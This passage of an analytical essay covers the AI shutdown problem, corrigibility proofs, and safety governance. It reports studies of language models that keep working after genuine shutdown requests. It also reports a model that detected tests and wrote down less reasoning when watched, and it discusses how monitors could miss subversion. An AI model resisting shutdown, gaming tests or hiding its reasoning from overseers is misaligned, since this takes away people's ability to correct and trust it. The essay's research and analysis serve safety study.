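The term *f* equals the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, minus the utility it expects from shutting down. In the example, *f* is 10 − 3 = 7, so both cases are worth 10 to the agent. It therefore has no reason to use resources to change the odds of a button press. If someone presses the button, *f* is already fixed, so the agent can increase its utility only by shutting down properly.

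However, the extra term also compensates the agent for damage to its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machinery respond to the shutdown button takes a little time, which lowers the agent's score by 0.1, while machinery that keeps running after a shutdown command would give the agent a score of −1,000.

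| Software | Task, if nobody presses | Shutdown score, if somebody presses | *f* | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery obeys the button | 9.9 | 3 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Machinery ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machinery that ignores the button because it gets 10 instead of 9.9 in either case. *f* cancels out the loss from a failed shutdown, however large that loss is. For the same reason, the agent wouldn't spend even a minute repairing a broken shutdown button. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which utility indifference does work, but one of them rules out this problem by assuming that the agent can still obey a shutdown command no matter what it did earlier.

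Soares and colleagues found another flaw. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected value when the button isn't pressed would be 10, and *f* would raise its value when the button is pressed to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive whenever a project went badly, so that people would press the button for it.

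### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the agent a different kind of goal. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human, but isn't sure what that is. When it considers an action, it can act at once without letting the human object, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

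Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +1 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −1. The human knows the true value, but makes the wrong choice with probability *e*.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability *e* | 0.6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × *e* = 0.6 − *e* |

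The robot does best to wait if the human never errs, because the human will then stop the action only when it is harmful. If the human makes mistakes, waiting is better than acting only when *e* is below 0.4.

This incentive disappears as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and the human errs with probability *e*, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and waiting is worth *p* − *e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the human must be less likely to make a mistake than the robot. When *p* is 0.99, the robot bypasses anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. When *p* is 1, it gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect human, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

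Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, but a robot that is certain what the human wants will wait only if the human is perfectly rational. They don't think a robot should always wait. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

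That is fine if the car does know better. But a superintelligence would probably learn a lot about what people want and see that they make many mistakes. It might then ignore them when it was confident but wrong. Soares and colleagues had already described a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would pay attention to evidence about the drugs but resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The robot's uncertainty protects people only if it covers the mistake they are trying to correct.

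The results of later versions of the game also depend on their assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the robot can each see things the other can't, and giving either of them more information can make the robot wait more or less often. So developers can't assume that better-informed supervisors will make a system more likely to defer.

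### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that the difficulty isn't limited to agents that maximise a utility function. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. He proves three theorems, which say roughly the following:

- **First Theorem.** An agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
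- **Second Theorem.** Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- **Third Theorem.** Agents patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will pay.

Thorstad (2026) lists the First Theorem's six conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers higher chances of better outcomes. It doesn't mind swapping one outcome for another if it is indifferent between them. It plans by predicting its own later choices. Finally, it cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of what happens as a result.

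To be sure that an agent will not interfere with its shutdown button, developers therefore have to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley hopes the theorems will guide the search for a solution in this way. On a first look, however, he found no condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and where doing so would clearly help.

Thorstad thinks the First Theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. It may take the request as evidence that continuing is dangerous, as in the off-switch game, or it may care about respecting people's wishes, which would break the last condition. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering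 with its button. Thorstad replies that an imperfectly obedient agent need not be so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after they had urgently told it to stop. His argument is a good reason not to treat the theorems as predictions, but it assumes that training will give the agent some concern for people's wishes, and the shutdown button is meant for cases where training has failed.

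### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley's own proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the sequence of what the agent does and what happens, up to its shutdown. Such an agent would prefer collecting three coins in a five-minute run to collecting two in a five-minute run. But it would have no preference between a five-minute run and a ten-minute run, however many coins each contained, so it would have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

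This differs from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, an extra £1 of salary for one will make them prefer it. But people often have no preference between two very different jobs and still have none after one employer adds £1. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Utility indifference requires two values to stay exactly equal, while a preferential gap can persist when either option changes.

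Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained agents in this way on small grids where they collect coins and can press a button that changes how long the game lasts. As Thorstad describes, the researchers scored the agents on two measures. Usefulness compares the coins that an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. Neutrality is

$$-\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l)\log_2\Pr(L=l)$$

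where Pr(*L* = *l*) is the probability that the agent's game has length *l*. It is highest when the agent is equally likely to end up with each possible length. The trained agents did almost as well as possible on both.

Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but pressing the button adds three more, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. Adding more coins that can be collected only in the longer game could make the loss arbitrarily large.

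Some of that loss is intended, since an agent that always extended its run to collect more coins would also have a reason to resist shutdown. People who want a neutral agent to run for longer can leave it on. But the agent becomes less useful if it also stops trying to avoid running out of battery, and we can't tell from good results on small grids how much usefulness an agent that does complicated work would lose.

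### A provably corrigible design

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' requirements at once. Nayebi first proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can satisfy them in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down for a reward of 0, or tamper with its reward so that it permanently receives more than twice the largest genuine reward. The reward function also mistakenly scores some disasters as slightly good. An agent that maximises this reward will resist shutdown whenever it expects to gain more by carrying on.

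Nayebi's agent instead has five scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference, which rewards the agent for proposing an action and waiting for approval.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Caution, which penalises actions that change what the agent could achieve later, especially irreversible ones.
5. The ordinary task.

The agent maximises their weighted sum:

$$U_A=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5$$

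Developers set the weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for breaking a safety rule. For example, if the weighted task score always lies between −10 and 10, the task can change the total by at most 20 points. An agent that would lose 150 points by acting without approval will wait for approval, unless it can make up the remaining 130 through its other scores.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal agent of this kind waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and then does the task as well as it can. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, the agent waits even if it is certain that the human is wrong. This isn't very surprising, since its most heavily weighted score rewards waiting.

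Nayebi also proves a result for agents that act over many rounds and can create other agents, which must inherit the same five scores. The result allows for small errors in the agent's learned scores and planning, and puts an upper limit on its chance of ever breaking a safety rule. However, its assumptions are very restrictive. The safety margins, which measure how far the safety scores outweigh what the agent could gain by sacrificing them, must all exceed

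$$\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount rate and *B*<sub>max</sub> is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score. The margin for caution is always less than α<sub>4</sub>, while *B*<sub>max</sub> is more than 4α<sub>4</sub>. These conditions can hold together only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must value a benefit one round away at less than a ninth of the same benefit now. With γ that low, each extra round also makes the upper limit more than nine times higher. The theorem therefore says little about patient agents on long tasks, which are the ones that Thornley's Third Theorem warns about.

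Nayebi adds that if attackers can rewrite the agent, no algorithm can determine, for every rewritten version, whether it will ever misbehave, again because of the halting problem. Even without attackers, developers would have to train a system to learn all five scores accurately. Nayebi regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem, but it may be most of the difficulty. If the learned score for truthfulness has gaps, a capable agent could find misleading statements that still score as truthful. Soares and colleagues make much the same complaint about penalties.

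### What current training achieves

Researchers disagree about how well training in familiar situations carries over to shutdown in new ones. Thorstad describes a model by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in which an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it perform optimally in training. Training therefore doesn't constrain the agent's behaviour in states it never visited, and in some of those states most of the possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that trained AI systems learn general concepts, so a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

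In several experiments, some language models kept working or interfered with a shutdown after learning it was coming. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran one of the larger studies, conclude that this behaviour can be difficult to eliminate in some leading models. Thorstad doubts that the behaviour shows much about catastrophes, because the models were in the middle of a task they had been told to finish, and continuing did no significant harm. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once their instructions explained how to comply. This suggests ambiguous instructions caused much of the resistance, though people may also give ambiguous instructions in a real emergency.

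Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), removed one source of ambiguity in *ShutdownMod* by letting agents check whether a shutdown request came from an authorised operator. They inserted requests into records of unfinished work and ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models. Overall, the agents failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

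They also ran tests in which agents had no way to check a request, and tests in which the request was hidden in a file or query result that the agent read while working. In the hidden-request tests, stopping was the mistake. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were as follows:

| Model | Kept going, could check the request | Kept going, could not check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
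| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Current training clearly can make models stop when told to, at least most of the time. These failure rates would probably be much higher if behaviour in new settings were as unconstrained as Krakovna and Kramár assume, although the settings may not have been new to the models. Still, good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. Qwen's failure rate was only 0.9% on the software repairs, but no model complied every time across all the tests.

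Suspicion explains some of the failures, but not all of them. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the agent had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. Kimi confirmed one request but put off stopping because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. On the two benchmarks, most agents that failed to comply didn't openly refuse, and just carried on issuing commands. (Stated reasons may not be the real ones, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge.)

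These tests measure only one part of corrigibility, which is whether an agent stops when asked. They don't measure whether it would deceive people to avoid being asked, or whether it would repair a broken off switch and build successors that also obey. The agents may also have recognised that some of the scenarios were tests. A failure rate of 0.1% may be tolerable for a coding assistant, but it is far too high if a single failure could be permanent.

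### Obedience in the wrong hands

A system that accepts correction from its operators could be dangerous if they are criminals or a dictator, and the formal definitions don't rule this out. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. To show that his design benefits people, he has to assume that the overseer switches the agent off whenever the evidence suggests that continuing would be worse, and that switching it off at the start does no harm on average. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, but says in a footnote that this is false.

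But a system can accept shutdown without obeying every order. It could refuse to help plan a murder and still let its operators switch it off. Someone who stole only the power to stop such a system could interrupt useful work, which might be serious in a hospital or a power station, but couldn't make the system hurt anyone. The power to modify it is much more dangerous, because a thief could retrain it to do whatever he liked. Developers can therefore make a system easy to stop and hard to modify, for instance by requiring several people to approve any change. The hidden-request tests show why even the power to stop a system needs some protection.

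These precautions don't help if the people with legitimate authority are the problem. A corrigible system relies on laws and institutions to restrain them, and those often fail. The alternative is a system that decides for itself whose corrections to accept, but it would need good values to decide well. If its training had gone wrong, it might reject corrections from the people trying to fix it.

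## Can safety be shown before a system is trained or released?

Biyani and colleagues tested shutdown on systems that companies had already built. If a single failure could be permanent, people would want good evidence before they trained or released a system. One standard is a mathematical guarantee that the probability of harm is below a stated number. A looser standard is a safety case, a structured argument like those nuclear operators make to regulators. Developers can also agree in advance to slow down or stop if they have neither.

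### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out the stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
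- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

Suppose that a town wants an AI system to run the pump that fills its water tank. In the world model, the town uses between 1 and 3 cm of water each minute, and the pump adds 4 cm if it is on. The specification is that the level must stay between 200 and 800 cm. The AI can be as complicated as anyone likes, but a small program between it and the pump enforces two rules:

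- The pump may be off only if the level is at least 203 cm.
- The pump may be on only if the level is at most 797 cm.

If the AI's choice breaks a rule, the program makes the opposite choice. This makes verification easy. With the pump off, the level falls by at most 3 cm, so it can't drop below 200. With the pump on, it rises by at most 3 cm, so it can't go above 800. The rules allow at least one choice at every level, so a tank that starts within the limits stays within them.

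Pumps and sensors also break. If the chance of a fault is at most one in a million per minute, and the verifier counts every fault as a violation, the chance of a violation in a day is at most 1,440 in a million, or about 0.14%. People can check all of this without understanding the AI.

But if a burst main drains 50 cm in a minute, the world model is false and the proof no longer applies. If somebody contaminates the water, the system can meet its specification while people fall ill. For Dalrymple and colleagues, how detailed the world model must be depends on the specification and the task, and it doesn't have to be complete. But it should include every possible future effect relevant to safety, and err on the side of caution where feasible.

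Engineers can model a water tank accurately enough to prove that its control system is safe. For a system that runs a company or looks for a cure for cancer, the model would also have to predict how people react to what the system does, and nobody has a model of society accurate enough for a proof. A very cautious model that allows for almost any outcome wouldn't help much, because the verifier would reject almost every action. The specification would also need a definition of harm that covers anything the system might do. AI systems could write the model and the specification, but people would still have to judge whether they were right, so the problem of supervising AI would remain.

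The objection seems decisive for open-ended agents at present, but not for bounded tasks. In 2024, the British research agency ARIA set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop the approach. No frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, seems to have a published guarantee of this kind yet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI relies instead on several layers of protection, including isolated test environments and monitoring, so that if one fails, others may limit the harm. Better AI will probably help most with the verifier, because people can use a proof checker on a proof whose author they don't trust, but have no equivalent way to check a world model.

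### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues make a related proposal to build a different kind of AI. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict things but wouldn't pursue goals. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability.

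The system would weigh the predictions of several theories by how likely each theory is to be right, instead of relying on the best one. Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical would poison people, and two theories fit the data. The first is 90% likely to be right and implies a 0.01% risk, while the second is 10% likely to be right and implies a 20% risk. The weighted average is about 2%, roughly 200 times the estimate from the first theory alone. Bengio and his colleagues want to use such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

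A system without goals has no instrumental reason to seek resources or resist shutdown, so the proposal would remove much of the usual argument for expecting an uncontrollable system. But anyone could turn such a system into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asked it which action was most likely to achieve some goal and then carried out the answer. The guardrail needs a definition of harm, and an agent more capable than the guardrail might find harmful actions that the guardrail rated as safe. Developers would also have to show that training had produced a system without goals. Building only a Scientist AI would not stop a company's competitors from building agents.

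### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts from a claim about safety, divides it into narrower claims, and supports each with evidence. A proof can be part of the evidence. For the water tank, a safety case would include the proof, but also maintenance records to justify the one-in-a-million fault rate and some reason to think the mains won't burst.

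OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

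Under OpenAI's guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should block a run if the model recognises too often that it is in a test. They should also attack their own test environments using versions of the model from the run itself, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior leaders should review the safety case, each with a veto, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

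The September guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and from there to release. But the people with vetoes work for the company, and the leaders accountable for the safety case are also in charge of the training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that developers should agree on how to test one another's models and challenge their safety cases, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports.

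### A case for a system stronger than its evaluators

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, is assessing at OpenAI whether models could secretly work against their developers. The assessment's four claims, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give an idea of what a case for safety would have to show. Each claim becomes harder to support when the system is more capable than the people checking it.

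| Claim | Evidence for it | Problem with a stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A review of the tasks and rewards | The system may find loopholes that the reviewers missed |
| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | Results of the tests | The system may know that it is in a test |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Records of what they did | People may not recognise an attempt |
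| People could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials in which models try to evade monitors | The system may not need to write its reasoning down |

The fourth claim matters most, because how much evaluators learn from finding no subversion depends on how good their monitoring is. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has tried to subvert its overseers, and then find no sign of it. If they would have caught an attempt 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would have caught it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%.

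Testing alone also can't establish very low failure rates. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, evaluators can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in a million times, they would need three million clean tests, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

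A convincing case that a stronger system is safe would need evidence that doesn't depend on its good behaviour in tests. Developers could train copies of the system to sabotage their work and measure how many of them monitors catch, although these copies may be clumsier at sabotage than a system that learned it on its own.

They could also rely more on containment. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape. But IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September, after the company had spent weeks strengthening its research systems, a configuration fault gave a model in training limited internet access. A safety case that relied on that barrier would have been wrong.

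The case would also have to show that people could react in time. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but deciding to give the order takes longer. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and that staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. Those two steps could take an hour, during which an agent could do a lot of damage.

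### Thresholds

A developer that can't yet make a good safety case could still commit to stopping at a particular level of capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three capabilities the company tracks, and sets two thresholds for it. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and must halt further development until it specifies safeguards that would be adequate.

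These conditions are specific, but OpenAI can change them. It says that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits for all developers on 22 November 2026. He would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

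$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Developers would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

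International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Pachocki didn't say what "well enough" means, how to measure it or who would check. Perplexity also depends on the text and on how a company divides it into tokens, so companies would all need to use the same test. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, with monitorability as the main condition for passing the first threshold. They also want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, even if it is perfectly aligned.

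### Pauses

Companies did hold back some of their work in 2026:

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | A few weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
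| Anthropic, November | The initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when they had done enough. OpenAI used its August pause to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. It wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the large run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

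*Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much it improved safety.

Anthropic didn't have to wait. It had once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its later delay shows that a company may slow down without having promised to, but people can't count on it. Rodriguez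 explains that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers, so none of them wants to go first.

Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build its successor. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing this to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor. However quickly AI did the rest of the work, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Neither would limit how much better each generation was. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. The company exempts alignment, security and safety work from the wait, and decides what belongs in those categories.

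### Outside evaluators

Promises like these would be worth more if outsiders could check them. In September 2026, two months after the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its first step, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, is for each developer to give a team of independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

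Anthropic has gone further towards this than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

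OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo has a team of six there for four months, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

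The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and funds the work, although the two already do business together. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators can report that a company broke its own rules, but at present they can't stop a training run.

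### Laws and proposed prohibitions

Some people think slowing down isn't enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories include Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The prohibition would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the system, as Yampolskiy would, and let people outside the company judge the proof.

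Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Any ban would also need a workable test for what it forbids. Rice's theorem rules out a test that is right about every program, but a law could set cautious limits on computing power or measured abilities, though these would sometimes forbid harmless systems.

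Very little of this is enforceable so far. OpenAI (2026) explains in its Frontier Governance Framework that some of its safety practices address legal requirements in California and the European Union, while others go beyond them. The agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September isn't legally enforceable. Amodei's waiting period and the Sanders–Casar ban were still proposals in early December 2026. Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's ideas, but asks in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* who would audit the companies' risk assessments and what would stop a company from gaming them.

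### Could safety measures make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that if AI really does threaten human existence, safety measures may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse. The argument about AI has four premises:

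1. A safety failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

An optimist can reject the first premise and hope that safety improves faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction doesn't. If AI also helps with safety, the balance between safety and danger may shift back and forth, and one bad shift could be catastrophic.

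Other people hope to limit the damage from a failure. The paper argues that this may spread failures over a wider range of times, and so of power levels, which is bad if damage grows quickly with power. For example, if damage is the square of the power level, a certain failure at level 5 causes 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failing at level 1 or level 9 causes 41 on average. The paper accepts that some measures could both make a failure less likely and reduce its damage, as handles fixed to a rock face could for a climber's fall.

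The first premise is stronger than the argument needs, because the argument can hold even if the later failure isn't certain. Suppose an early failure would do damage *D*<sub>1</sub>, and safety measures would replace it with a probability *q* of a later failure that does damage *D*<sub>2</sub>. The measures are worthwhile if *qD*<sub>2</sub> is less than *D*<sub>1</sub>. If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the later one a million, *q* must be below 1%. If the later failure would kill everyone, *q* must be below about one in 800,000.

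But this calculation stops at the first failure. If developers carry on after an early disaster, they may still have the later one, with some probability *r*. The expected damage is then

$$D_1+rD_2\ \text{without the safety measures, and}\quad qD_2\ \text{with them.}$$

The safety measures are now better whenever *q* is no larger than *r*, so the argument works only if an early disaster would reduce the chance of a later one more than the safety measures would. The difference can be small. The measures do more harm than good once *q* exceeds *r* by more than *D*<sub>1</sub>/*D*<sub>2</sub>, which is one percentage point if the early disaster would kill 10,000 people and the later one a million. The authors doubt that people would learn enough from a failure to prevent the next one, which makes it harder for them to claim that *q* exceeds *r*.

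They reply that the same reasoning applies to every climb, so refusing chalk each time would keep every fall low. But AI developers don't have to start again from the ground after an accident, as a climber does, because they still have their chips, their research and usually their models. OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face incident and then released a more capable model. That incident killed nobody, so it wasn't a failure by the authors' definition, but it led to pauses and better safeguards. People can evidently learn something from an incident that isn't a catastrophe, though the breach of 20 September suggests that they don't learn everything from the first one.

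The third premise also fails for some safety measures. A pause or a prohibition is more like telling the climber to stop at four feet, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention that a ban on some AI research might follow from their argument. A flawed safety case is much more like the chalk, because it lets a company train a more powerful system without making that system any safer.

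## Is the intelligence explosion defined well enough to analyse?

Some proposed rules for AI companies, such as Amodei's waiting period between generations of models, aim to slow down AI that helps build better AI. Anyone who writes such a rule has to know what it should prevent. But authors use "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" to mean quite different things, and many describe growth in a quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

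### What makes a problem well-posed

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only a little when the data change a little. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea in 1902.

Suppose someone measures the temperature at every point along a metal bar and wants to predict the temperatures an hour from now. This problem is well-posed, because heat spreads along the bar in only one way and a small error in the measurements causes only a small error in the forecast. Working out the temperatures an hour ago is not well-posed. Bars that started out very differently can end up almost the same, so a tiny measurement error can change the answer completely.

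An intelligence explosion is a story about the future and not an equation, so these conditions apply to it only by analogy. They suggest three tests for a scenario:

- Definition: people looking back could agree on whether it had happened.
- Outcome: the premises, if they are true, settle what happens.
- Stability: the conclusion stays the same if someone picks a different but equally reasonable scale, or gets a number slightly wrong.

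Good's original argument fails the outcome test, because every machine could design a better one while the gains kept shrinking.

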